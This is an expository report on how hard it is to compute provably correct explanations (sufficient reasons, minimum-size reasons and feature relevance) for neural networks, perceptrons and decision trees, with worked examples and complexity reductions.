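# How depth, width and structure affect the complexity of explaining neural network decisions

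## Sufficient reasons, relevant features and measures of network size

A sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant's income and existing debt form a sufficient reason, no change to age, address or occupation could have turned the rejection into an approval. Sufficient reasons belong to formal explainability, a branch of machine learning research that looks for provably correct explanations. Better-known tools such as LIME and SHAP, which score each feature's influence, mostly rely on sampling or approximation and give no such guarantee.

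Computing an explanation with this guarantee takes time, and how much depends on the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing the interpretability of models on this basis. For a given kind of explanation, one class of models counts as more interpretable than another if its explanation problem is in a strictly lower complexity class. Neural networks do badly by this measure, but the result concerns the class of networks of every size and shape. Many real networks have few layers, few neurons, narrow layers or a simple pattern of connections. Determining whether any of these limits makes explanations easier to compute requires exact definitions of both the explanation problems and the limits.

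### Three questions about one decision

Suppose a classifier f maps n binary features x1, …, xn to an output of 0 or 1. Given an input and a set S of features, a completion of S is any full input that matches the given one on the features in S. The other features can take any values. The set S is a sufficient reason if f gives every completion the same output as the original input. The set of all n features is always a sufficient reason, since its only completion is the input itself. The empty set is a sufficient reason only if f is constant.

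A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, defined minimal sufficient reasons under the name PI-explanations (for "prime implicant"), and later authors often write "abductive explanations". Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, write "subset-minimal" for minimal and "cardinally-minimal" for minimum.

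Three yes/no questions cover most of what people want to know about such reasons:

- Checking: is a given set S a sufficient reason?
- Minimum size: given a number k, is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- Relevance: does a given feature belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason?

The relevance question comes up when a feature is sensitive. For example, an auditor may care less about a particular explanation than about whether gender can appear in any of them.

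As a running example, let f = (x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3), which outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise. On the input 111 the output is 1. The set {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason, because x1 = 1 selects x2 and x2 is 1. So is {x2, x3}, because whichever feature x1 selects, its value is 1. The set {x1, x3} is not a sufficient reason, because the completion 101 gives 0. No single feature suffices, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. The answer to the minimum-size question is therefore yes for k = 2 and no for k = 1, and all three features are relevant.

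Relevance depends on the input as well as on f. On the input 110 the output is again 1, but {x2, x3} is no longer a sufficient reason, since 010 gives 0. The only minimal sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant to this decision even though it affects the output of f on other inputs.

Fixing more features leaves fewer completions, so a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. This property, monotonicity, makes a minimal sufficient reason easy to find if sufficiency can be checked. The procedure starts with all n features, tries to delete each in turn, and keeps a deletion if the remaining set is still sufficient. After n checks, the remaining set is minimal. The order of deletion determines which reason it finds. For f on input 111, trying x1 first gives {x2, x3}, and trying x3 first gives {x1, x2}. These two reasons are the same size, but the results can also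 differ greatly in size. For "x1 or (x2 and x3 and … and xn)" on the all-ones input, {x1} is a sufficient reason, but a run that deletes x1 first ends with the other n − 1 features. The procedure therefore does not solve the harder problem of finding a minimum reason.

### A test for relevance

A feature t is relevant exactly when some sufficient reason S, not necessarily minimal, contains t and stops being sufficient when t is removed. This test is simpler than applying the definition directly, which means searching through minimal sufficient reasons.

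If t is relevant, it belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, and dropping t from that reason destroys sufficiency. For the converse, suppose S is sufficient but S without t is not. Deleting features from S, as above, eventually leaves a minimal sufficient reason M. If M did not contain t, it would lie inside S without t, and by monotonicity S without t would be sufficient, contradicting the assumption. So M contains t, and t is relevant. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) proved the key step in this form and used it to design algorithms.

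The difficulty is in choosing S. In the running example, removing x1 from the full set {x1, x2, x3} leaves {x2, x3}, which is still sufficient, so testing the full set doesn't reveal that x1 is relevant. Removing x1 from {x1, x2} does break sufficiency, which shows that x1 is relevant. Testing only the full set determines whether a feature belongs to every minimal sufficient reason. Huang and colleagues call such a feature necessary, and x2 is the only one on 111. Necessity takes one check, while relevance may require a search over exponentially many sets.

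The proof relies on monotonicity, which some notions of explanation lack. A popular relaxation only requires the output to stay the same with probability at least δ when the free features are random. If the free features are set by fair coin flips, fixing x3 = 1 keeps f at 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing x1 = 1 as well lowers this to 1/2, because f then depends only on x2. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, discuss this failure and its consequence that even a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard to find for decision trees, whereas a minimal ordinary reason can be found in polynomial time.

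Relevance can also be determined from changes that flip the decision. On 111, changing x2 alone flips the output of f. Changing x1 and x3 together also flips it, but changing only one of them does not. The minimal flipping sets are therefore {x2} and {x1, x3}, and each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one feature from each. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) uses this duality to show that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some minimal flipping set.

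### ReLU networks, binarized networks and their size

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network of neurons arranged in layers, where each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output neuron applies a step function, which gives 1 if its sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The cut-off at 0 makes these networks hard to analyse. Without it, the layers reduce to a single affine map and, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes, the standard verification questions become linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

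The small ReLU network below computes parity, outputting 1 when an odd number of its three features are 1.

| Layer | Neuron | Output | On 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | a | max(0, x1 + x2) | 2 |
| First hidden | b | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 |
| First hidden | c | max(0, x3) | 1 |
| Second hidden | d | max(0, a − 2b + c) | 1 |
| Second hidden | e | max(0, a − 2b + c − 1) | 0 |
| Output | – | 1 if 2d − 4e − 1 ≥ 0, else 0 | 1 |

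The combination a − 2b equals 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and neuron c carries x3 forward. The second hidden layer combines this result with x3 in the same way. Depth is the number of hidden layers, so this network has depth 2. Width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, not counting the inputs, so its width is 3. It has 5 hidden neurons. Flipping any one feature flips the parity, so for every input the only sufficient reason is the full set of features. A long explanation therefore does not imply that the network is large or that the explanation was hard to find.

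A network of depth L and width w has at most L × w hidden neurons. Capping the number of hidden neurons also caps depth and width, but capping only depth or only width leaves the other unlimited. None of these caps limits the number of inputs. Other measures, such as treewidth and rank-width, describe the shape of the connection graph. Barceló and colleagues include the output layer when they count "k layers", so their networks have depth k − 1 in this report's terms.

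Binarized networks instead restrict the arithmetic. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) defines them as networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or +1. Each neuron therefore counts the inputs that agree in sign with their weights and compares the count with a threshold. For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1, +1 and bias −1 outputs +1 when x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 is at least 0. If +1 means true, this happens exactly when at least two of "x1", "not x2" and "x3" hold. In general, if c of a neuron's m inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is c − (m − c) = 2c − m, so a neuron with bias b outputs +1 when c is at least (m − b)/2. Trained binarized networks also rescale each sum before taking its sign, which only moves the threshold or reverses the comparison.

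### How hard the three questions are

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by how the computation they require in the worst case grows with the length of the input, which here includes the network's description. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those where every yes-answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every no-answer has such a certificate.

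Checking whether S is a sufficient reason belongs to coNP, because one completion with the other output, such as 101 for {x1, x3} above, shows that S is not sufficient, and running the network on it confirms this. Barceló and colleagues proved that for MLPs with no limit on size the problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. A ReLU neuron can imitate a NOT gate, as max(0, 1 − x), and an AND gate with m inputs, as max(0, x1 + … + xm − (m − 1)), so a computer can build an equivalent network for any Boolean formula in polynomial time. To test whether the formula is a tautology (always true), we can run that network on the all-zeros input. If the output is 0, the formula is not a tautology. If it is 1, the formula is a tautology exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason. A polynomial-time checker for sufficient reasons would therefore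 also recognise tautologies in polynomial time, which is the standard coNP-complete problem.

Binarized networks are no easier to explain in general. Goyal and Dutta (2026) proved in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes such a network output +1. If no input does, the empty set is a sufficient reason for an output of −1.

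The minimum-size question is whether there is a set of at most k features such that every completion keeps the output. Problems of this form, where some choice must pass an easy check for every response, make up the class Σ2p, which complexity theorists believe to be strictly harder than NP. Barceló and colleagues showed that the minimum-size question is Σ2p-complete for MLPs. Refaeli and colleagues restate this for practical tools by counting calls to a neural network verifier, each of which may be slow. Finding a minimal reason takes about n calls, but under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of calls is enough to find a minimum one in the worst case.

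The test above gives relevance the same form. A feature t is relevant exactly when there is a set S containing t such that every completion of S keeps the output and some completion of S without t changes it. Relevance is therefore in Σ2p. It is also Σ2p-hard, because Huang and colleagues proved this hardness in 2021 for formulas that are an OR of ANDs, and ReLU networks can simulate those formulas.

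| Question | Unrestricted ReLU networks | Any class of models where checking is in P |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | coNP-complete | in P |
| Minimum size | Σ2p-complete | in NP |
| Relevance | Σ2p-complete | in NP |

The last column shows why the difficulty of checking matters for the other two questions. If a restriction on the network makes checking easy, the "every completion" part of those questions can be computed in polynomial time. Only the choice of a set remains, though that can still be hard.

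### When one number stays small

A statement such as "explanation is easy for networks with few neurons" involves both the input length and the number of neurons. Parameterized complexity treats one quantity, here the number of neurons, as a parameter k, separate from the input length. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time g(k) times a fixed polynomial in the input length, for some computable function g. It is in XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, with an exponent that may grow with k.

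The gap between XP and FPT is large in practice. Suppose checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is in P, and the parameter is the size k of the reason. The minimum-size problem is then in XP, because it can be solved by trying every set of k features. With 100 features, there are about 75 million sets to try for k = 5 and about 17 trillion for k = 10. An FPT algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps, where n is the number of features, would need around 100,000 steps for k = 10.

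To argue that an XP problem has no FPT algorithm, researchers use the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on between FPT and XP. The hierarchy is defined using the problem of deciding whether a given Boolean circuit can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are set to 1. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this one for circuits of constant depth in which every path passes through at most t gates that have more than two inputs. Finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph is complete for W[1], and researchers don't expect it to have an FPT algorithm. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) used the W-hierarchy to analyze the complexity of explaining decision trees, rule lists and their ensembles.

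A problem is worse than W-hard if it is already NP-hard or coNP-hard when the parameter equals some constant, because then even an XP algorithm would imply P = NP. The size of the reason is such a parameter for general networks. At k = 0, the minimum-size question asks whether the network is constant, which is coNP-hard by the tautology argument. Looking only for very short reasons therefore does not make the problem tractable when checking a reason is itself hard. Depth is also such a parameter, as Barceló and colleagues point out that all their hardness results for MLPs hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

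### Large weights and real-valued inputs

The encoding of the weights can change the complexity results because it affects the input length. A weight of one million takes 20 bits in binary but a million strokes in unary. An algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the value of the weights is therefore polynomial in the input length under unary encoding but exponential under binary.

Counting shows the effect on a single neuron. The problem is to count the completions of a given set of fixed features that make the neuron output 1. Barceló and colleagues proved that this is #P-complete (#P is the counting counterpart of NP) when the weights are written in binary, but takes polynomial time when they are integers written in unary. The polynomial algorithm fills in a table whose entry for i and C is the number of subsets of the first i weights with sum at most C, and it computes each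 entry from two earlier ones. For 50 weights of at most 100, the table has at most 250,000 entries. For 50 weights of 50 bits each, it can have more than 10^18 entries, although the weights take only 2,500 bits to write down.

A hardness proof that needs enormous weights does not rule out a fast algorithm for networks with modest ones. Proofs that build a network with many neurons rarely need such large weights. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that ReLU verification is NP-hard even when the weights and biases take only three values of different sign. The encoding of the numbers matters most when the network has only a few neurons, because the hardness can then come only from large numbers. It matters little in binarized networks, since a neuron with m inputs has only m + 2 meaningfully different thresholds.

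Whether a set of features is a sufficient reason also depends on the range of the inputs. Consider a ReLU network with one input x that outputs 1 when max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x) is at least 1/2. This sum equals |2x − 1|. It is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so with a binary input the network is constant and the empty set is a sufficient reason. If x can take any value between 0 and 1, the empty set is not sufficient, because the network outputs 0 at x = 1/2. Many papers on real-valued inputs also confine the free features to a neighbourhood of the original input, as Refaeli and colleagues do with a radius ε. With x = 1 as the original input, the empty set is then sufficient exactly when ε ≤ 1/4.

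With real inputs there are infinitely many completions, yet checking a ReLU network stays in coNP. A certificate can list which hidden neurons are above their cut-off, which makes the network affine, and a linear program can then complete the check. Real inputs do change the role of the number of inputs n as a parameter. With yes/no features, running the network on all 2^n inputs is already an FPT algorithm. With real features, the natural brute-force method enumerates the regions on which the network is affine, and one hidden layer of m neurons can produce on the order of m^n regions. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the dependence on n in this method is essentially the best possible, even for one hidden layer with small, sparse weights.

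Converting real or many-valued features into yes/no ones does not remove the difference. Suppose a model encodes age as three yes/no features: under 30, 30 to 39, and 40 or over. A check that lets the three vary independently also includes combinations that put a person in two age bands or in none, so it may reject a valid reason. Huang and colleagues warn in the same 2021 paper that explanations remain sound only if the algorithm groups the yes/no features that came from the same original feature.

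## A single neuron compared with a decision tree

A multilayer perceptron with no hidden layers is a single neuron, or perceptron. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression and other linear classifiers make their yes/no decisions this way. People often describe linear models and decision trees as interpretable, so they are a useful baseline for networks with hidden layers.

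For both models, a computer can check a sufficient reason in linear time, so the minimum-size and relevance questions are in NP. Finding a minimum-size reason is easy for a perceptron but NP-hard for a decision tree, while deciding relevance is easy for a decision tree but NP-complete for a perceptron.

### The greedy algorithm for a perceptron

Suppose a perceptron has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, and each feature is named by its weight. On the input 1111 the weighted sum is 11, so the output is 1. The slack is the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold, here 5.

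To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, we only need to look at the completion that lowers the sum the most. All the weights here are positive, so this completion sets every free feature to 0. Freeing a feature therefore lowers the worst-case sum by that feature's weight, and a set is sufficient exactly when the weights of the free features add up to at most 5.

When some weights are negative, we measure how far each feature's worst value would lower the sum from its current level. For example, weights 3, −5 and −2 with threshold 0 and input 101 give a sum of 1, so the slack is 1. Switching off the first feature would lower the sum by 3, and switching on the second would lower it by 5. The third already has its worst value, so it is the only feature we can free. When the output is 0, we instead measure how far each feature could raise the sum, and the total for the freed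 features must stay below the gap to the threshold.

Barceló and colleagues use these costs in a greedy algorithm that finds a minimum sufficient reason. It keeps features in descending order of cost until the total cost of the remaining features is no more than the slack. In the first example, this total is 11 before any feature is kept and 6 after keeping the feature with cost 5. Also keeping the feature with cost 3 reduces the total to 3, which is within the slack, so these two features form a minimum sufficient reason.

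The algorithm is correct by an exchange argument. A feature's impact is how far changing it can push the neuron toward the opposite decision. Suppose a sufficient reason contains one feature but leaves out another with higher impact. Swapping the two lowers the total impact of the free features, so the new set is also sufficient and has the same size. Repeating this turns any sufficient reason of size k into the k features with the highest impact. So if those k features are not sufficient, no set of size k is.

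The set {3, 2, 1} is also a minimal sufficient reason, because freeing feature 5 uses all the slack and no other feature can then be freed. The deletion procedure from the previous section returns this larger set if it tries to delete 5 first. If it starts with the features that use the least slack, it deletes 1 and 2, fails to delete 3 and 5, and returns {5, 3}. For a perceptron, deleting features in increasing order of the slack they use always gives a minimum sufficient reason.

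The greedy algorithm works for weights of any size because it only sorts and adds them. It also works for real-valued features that range over an interval, because a weighted sum is lowest when each free feature is at one end of its interval. A perceptron therefore has no dip in the middle of the range like the one in the |2x − 1| example.

### Relevance as a voting problem

A feature t passes the relevance test from the previous section if we can free some of the other features without exceeding the slack, but freeing t as well would exceed it. If freeing t uses c of the slack, freeing those other features must use more than the slack minus c and at most the slack.

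In the first example, the feature with weight 1 is relevant if we can free other features whose weights add up to exactly 5. Freeing the feature with weight 5 is enough, and it leaves {3, 2, 1} as a reason that contains the feature with weight 1. If the threshold rises from 6 to 7, the slack drops to 4, and no combination of 5, 3 and 2 adds up to 4. The feature with weight 1 is then irrelevant, although its weight has not changed.

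Game theorists study the same problem in weighted voting games. Each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A dummy is a player who never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Any perceptron decision becomes such a game if we treat the features as players, their costs as weights, and the total cost minus the slack as the quota. The winning coalitions are then the sufficient reasons. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) proves that a player is a dummy exactly when no minimal winning coalition contains it, so the dummies are the irrelevant features.

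A voter with positive weight can still be a dummy, meaning that its vote never changes the result. *Shapley-Shubik Voting Power* gives the example of four voters with weights 5, 4, 3 and 1 and a quota of 7. Any two of the three larger voters win together, and the smallest is a dummy because no combination of the others weighs exactly 6. If the same 13 votes are split 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the smallest voter can be decisive, because 4 + 2 = 6. Influence also depends on the quota. *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* considers n players, one with weight n and the rest with weight 1. With a quota of 1, all players have equal power, and with a quota of n, everyone but the largest is a dummy.

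Matsui and Matsui proved that identifying dummy players in weighted majority games is NP-hard. Similarly, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that deciding whether a feature is irrelevant is coNP-complete for perceptrons, so deciding whether it is relevant is NP-complete.

The hardness comes from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of positive integers add up to exactly T. The reduction to a relevance question doubles every integer, uses the results as weights, adds one more feature of weight 1, and sets the threshold to 2T + 1. On the all-ones input, the extra feature is relevant exactly when some of the other weights add up to 2T. For the integers 3, 5 and 8 and T = 11, the weights are 6, 10, 16 and 1 and the threshold is 23. The extra feature is relevant because 6 + 16 = 22. For T = 10, the threshold is 21, and the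 extra feature is irrelevant because no combination of 6, 10 and 16 adds up to 20.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder than finding a minimum reason. The greedy algorithm finds a minimum reason because a lower free cost is always better, so the best set of each size is obvious. For relevance, the free cost must fall within a particular range, which is narrow for a low-cost feature. Relevance is easier to decide for high-cost features. If a feature is relevant, a swap like the one above shows that every feature with an equal or higher cost is relevant too. The irrelevant features are therefore always the ones with the lowest costs, and the hard part is finding the cutoff.

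If the weights are small integers, this is also easy, using a simpler version of the table method for counting completions. The method starts with a list of achievable totals containing only 0. For each feature other than t, it adds that feature's cost to every total, keeps both the old and new totals, and discards any that exceed the slack. For the feature with cost 1 and threshold 6, the list grows from {0} to {0, 5}, then {0, 3, 5}, then {0, 2, 3, 5}. The final list contains the required total of 5, so the feature is relevant. With threshold 7, the final list is {0, 2, 3}, which lacks the required total of 4, so the feature is irrelevant.

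For 1,000 features with 8-bit integer weights, each weight has an absolute value of at most 128, so this takes at most about 128 million additions, which a laptop can do quickly. As with counting, only large weights make the problem hard. Rounding the weights to a few digits therefore removes the difficulty, but the explanation is then of a slightly different model.

### Checking a decision tree leaf by leaf

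A decision tree tests one feature at each internal node, and the result determines which branch to follow. The output is the label of the leaf at the end of the path. The function f from the previous section, which outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise, can be written as a small decision tree. Its root tests x1, one branch then tests x2, and the other tests x3.

To check whether a set S of features is sufficient, Barceló and colleagues delete every branch of the tree that contradicts the fixed values of those features. S is sufficient exactly when all the leaves that are still reachable have the same label. This works because no path tests the same feature twice, so for each reachable leaf there is a way to set the other features that leads to it.

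The same check can proceed leaf by leaf. Each leaf with the opposite label has a conflict set, which is the set of features whose values in the input differ from those on the path to that leaf. Changing the input can lead it to that leaf only if every feature in the conflict set changes, so fixing any one of them keeps the input from reaching the leaf. A set of features is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every conflict set.

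| Leaf of f with output 0 | Conflict set on input 111 | Conflict set on input 110 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | {x2} | {x2} |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | {x1, x3} | {x1} |

For the input 111, a sufficient reason must contain x2 and at least one of x1 and x3. For the input 110, it must contain both x1 and x2.

The features on the input's own path always form a sufficient reason, but some of them may be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues (2021) give an example of a tree that predicts what hardware a customer will buy. For a student aged 40 or over with a poor credit rating, the path tests student status, credit rating and age before predicting a tablet, although age and credit rating together are enough to guarantee that prediction. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the number of unnecessary features on a path can grow as fast as the total number of features. An algorithm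 can remove these by trying to delete each feature in turn and using the linear-time check to test whether the remaining features are still sufficient.

### Relevance for decision trees

Conflict sets also give a polynomial-time test for relevance. The test lists the conflict sets of all leaves with the opposite label and discards every set that strictly contains another. A feature is relevant exactly when it appears in one of the remaining sets.

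Conflict sets that contain another conflict set must be discarded, or irrelevant features can be counted as relevant. Suppose a tree tests x2 at the root, then tests x1 on both branches and outputs the value of x1. On input 11, the conflict sets are {x1} and {x1, x2}. The second contains the first, so we discard it and correctly find that x2 is irrelevant.

To see why the test works, suppose t belongs to a remaining conflict set C. Fixing t and every feature outside C blocks the leaf for C, but only because t is fixed. It also blocks every other leaf with the opposite label, because any unblocked leaf would have a conflict set strictly inside C, and the procedure would have discarded C. So the fixed set is sufficient but would not be without t, which means t is relevant.

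Conversely, suppose t is relevant. Then some sufficient reason contains t and would fail to block some leaf without it. That leaf's conflict set either remains after the discarding or contains a smaller set that does. The sufficient reason must include a feature from that remaining set, and t is the only one it can include, so t belongs to the set. The remaining sets are the minimal flipping sets from the previous section, which Huang and colleagues use to prove the result. Each leaf contributes at most one set, so there are never more remaining sets than leaves.

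An input can have a huge number of minimal reasons even when this list is short. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes a tree of depth k with 2k − 1 decision nodes and an input that has 2^(k−1) minimum sufficient reasons. The tree for f on 111 is the case k = 2. At k = 21, the tree has 41 decision nodes and the input has more than a million minimum reasons, but the relevance test needs to check at most 42 leaves.

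The test depends on the model being a tree. A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) is like a decision tree except that different branches can lead into the same node. Checking still takes linear time, but a small diagram can have exponentially many paths, so listing a conflict set for each path may take exponential time. Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that deciding relevance is NP-hard for FBDDs.

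The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause of a Boolean formula true. It gives each occurrence of a variable its own feature and adds a target feature x0. When x0 is 1, the diagram checks that every clause contains a true literal. When x0 is 0, it checks whether two true literals contradict each other, such as "x" in one clause and "not x" in another. The input makes every literal true and sets x0 to 1.

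A sufficient reason must then fix at least one literal in each clause. It also needs x0 unless these literals include a contradictory pair, in which case the output is 1 whatever x0 is. So x0 is relevant exactly when we can pick one literal from each clause without a contradiction, that is, when the formula is satisfiable. Bassan and colleagues accordingly list irrelevance as coNP-complete for FBDDs, which they describe as a generalization of decision trees, but this result does not carry over to decision trees.

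### Why a minimum reason is hard to find in a tree

A minimum sufficient reason for a tree is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every conflict set. Finding such a set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard in general. Trees can produce only some collections of conflict sets, so NP-hardness for trees needs a separate proof.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) gives a simple reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. Each node is a feature, and the input is all ones. The root of the tree tests an arbitrary node y. If y is 0, the tree tests y's neighbours one by one and outputs 0 as soon as one of them is 0, or 1 if none is. If y is 1, the tree continues in the same way on the graph without y. When no edges remain, it outputs 1.

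The tree outputs 0 only when y and one of its neighbours are both 0 and all the other features on that path are 1. The conflict sets are therefore exactly the edges of the graph, and the sufficient reasons are exactly its vertex covers. The tree has at most one decision node for each node and edge of the graph, so building it takes polynomial time.

The original proof by Barceló and colleagues uses dominating sets in directed graphs without cycles. A set of nodes is dominating if every node outside it has an incoming edge from a node in it. Their tree has one conflict set for each graph node, containing that node and every node with an edge into it.

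Even checking whether a given reason is minimum is hard for a decision tree. *ExplAIner* (2026) shows this by adding to a tree k + 1 new features that together guarantee the decision. These features are a minimum reason for the new tree exactly when the original tree has no sufficient reason with k or fewer features. For a perceptron, we can run the greedy algorithm and compare the size of its result with that of the given reason. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) reports that the minimum-size question for trees stays NP-complete even if a reason only has to preserve the output with probability δ, for every δ strictly between 0 and 1.

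The hardness matters less for shallow trees. In a tree of depth d, every conflict set has at most d features. The input's path is a sufficient reason with at most d features, so a minimum reason has at most d features too. A search for one can pick a conflict set that the current selection misses, try each of its features in turn, and repeat until the selection hits every set. This takes at most d choices with at most d options each, so the search explores at most d^d branches, and the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the depth of the tree. Huang and colleagues capped their trees at depth 6 in their experiments, where the bound is 46,656. At depth 20 it is about 10^26, although a real search can abandon most branches early.

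### Which model is easier to explain

The table also includes two related problems that Barceló and colleagues studied: counting the completions that give output 1, and finding the fewest input changes that flip the decision. For a tree, the fewest changes are those to the features in the smallest conflict set. For a perceptron, you can find them by first flipping the features that move the weighted sum furthest toward the opposite decision.

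| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | in P | in P |
| Minimum size | in P | NP-complete |
| Relevance | NP-complete, in P for small integer weights | in P |
| Counting completions | #P-complete, in P for small integer weights | in P |
| Fewest changes | in P | in P |

Neither model is easier on every question, but the tree has an advantage only when the perceptron's weights can be high-precision. If the weights are small integers, the perceptron is at least as easy as the tree in every row.

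The tree's advantage extends to explanations of the whole model. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. A non-constant function has exactly one minimal set of this kind, made up of the features the function depends on. For a tree, an algorithm can check a candidate set in polynomial time by looking for two leaves with different labels whose paths agree on the chosen features. For a perceptron, the check is coNP-complete, and the proof again uses subset sum.

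All these results give running time relative to model size, but a perceptron and a decision tree can need very different sizes to compute the same function. A perceptron with 20 weights of 1 and threshold 10 outputs 1 when at least half of its 20 features are 1. In an equivalent decision tree, any path that ends in output 1 must test at least 10 features that are 1. Two different inputs with exactly 10 ones therefore cannot share a leaf, so the tree needs at least 184,756 leaves. An algorithm that is linear in the size of this tree may be slower than an exponential search on the perceptron. Conversely, no perceptron computes f, because raising x1 from 0 to 1 can turn the output on or off depending on x2 and x3, while x1's weight can only move the sum in one direction.

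## One hidden layer: checking and finding sufficient reasons

No perceptron can compute f = (x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3), but a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can. The formula for f is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means it is an OR of terms, each an AND of literals (features or negated features). Any DNF converts to a network with one hidden layer and one neuron per term. Each hidden neuron adds the unnegated features in its term and subtracts the negated ones. Its bias is 1 minus the number of features it adds, so on yes/no inputs it outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 if not. The output neuron gives 1 when the hidden outputs sum to at least 1.

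For f, the hidden neurons are max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x3 − x1). On the input 111, {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason because it keeps the first neuron on. {x2, x3} is also a sufficient reason, but it matches neither neuron:

| Completion of {x2, x3} | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | max(0, x3 − x1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When x1 changes, one neuron switches off and the other switches on. The same can happen with many more neurons. Suppose 10 selector features select one of 1,024 data features, and the network outputs its value. The network's DNF has one term per data feature, with one neuron for each term. If all the data features are 1, they form a sufficient reason, even though each of the 1,024 neurons is on for only one setting of the selectors.

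A fast test computes the lowest value each neuron can take, one neuron at a time, and adds these values. If the total is at least 1, the set is sufficient. The test accepts {x1, x2} but rejects {x2, x3}, because fixing x2 and x3 still allows each neuron to be 0 on its own.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* studies a similar shortcut for random forests, which decide by a majority vote of decision trees. A "majoritary reason" guarantees the votes of some fixed majority of the trees, and a greedy algorithm finds one quickly. In the worst case, every majoritary reason is far longer than any minimal sufficient reason. In the experiments, though, the majoritary reasons were slightly shorter than the minimal sufficient reasons that an exact method found. No feature could be removed from those sufficient reasons, but they were not necessarily the shortest possible.

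### Checking a set is coNP-complete

An exact check must show that no completion turns all the neurons off at once. This is as hard as deciding whether a DNF is a tautology, which is coNP-complete. The earlier reduction from general formulas shows this, since the network it builds for a DNF needs only one hidden layer.

For example, these four neurons come from the four possible terms on two features:

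- max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- max(0, x1 − x2)
- max(0, x2 − x1)
- max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

Exactly one hidden neuron is on for each input, so the network always outputs 1 and the empty set is a sufficient reason. If we delete any one of these neurons, the network outputs 0 on one of the four inputs. With 100 features, there may be only one input among 2^100 that gives 0.

The problem stays coNP-complete when every term has at most three literals. Each hidden neuron then takes at most three features as input, with weights of 1 or −1, so the hardness does not depend on large numbers, unlike the hardness of relevance in a perceptron.

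Testing whether a DNF is a tautology takes polynomial time if every term has at most two literals. Checking a sufficient reason is still hard for networks whose hidden neurons each take only two features as input, because the output can depend on how many hidden neurons are on. MAX-2-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment makes at least k of m two-literal clauses true. We can build one hidden neuron per clause that is on when the clause is false, and have the output neuron give 1 when at least m − k + 1 of them are on. The empty set is then a sufficient reason for the output 1 exactly when no assignment makes at least k clauses true.

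When a DNF network outputs 0, checking is easy because a set is sufficient exactly when its fixed values make at least one literal false in every term. Which output is easy to check depends on the network, however. If the output neuron instead gives 1 exactly when every hidden neuron is off, the network computes the negation of the DNF, so checking is easy for output 1 and hard for output 0. The negation can be written in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses that are each an OR of literals. One hidden layer can therefore also represent any CNF, with one neuron per clause.

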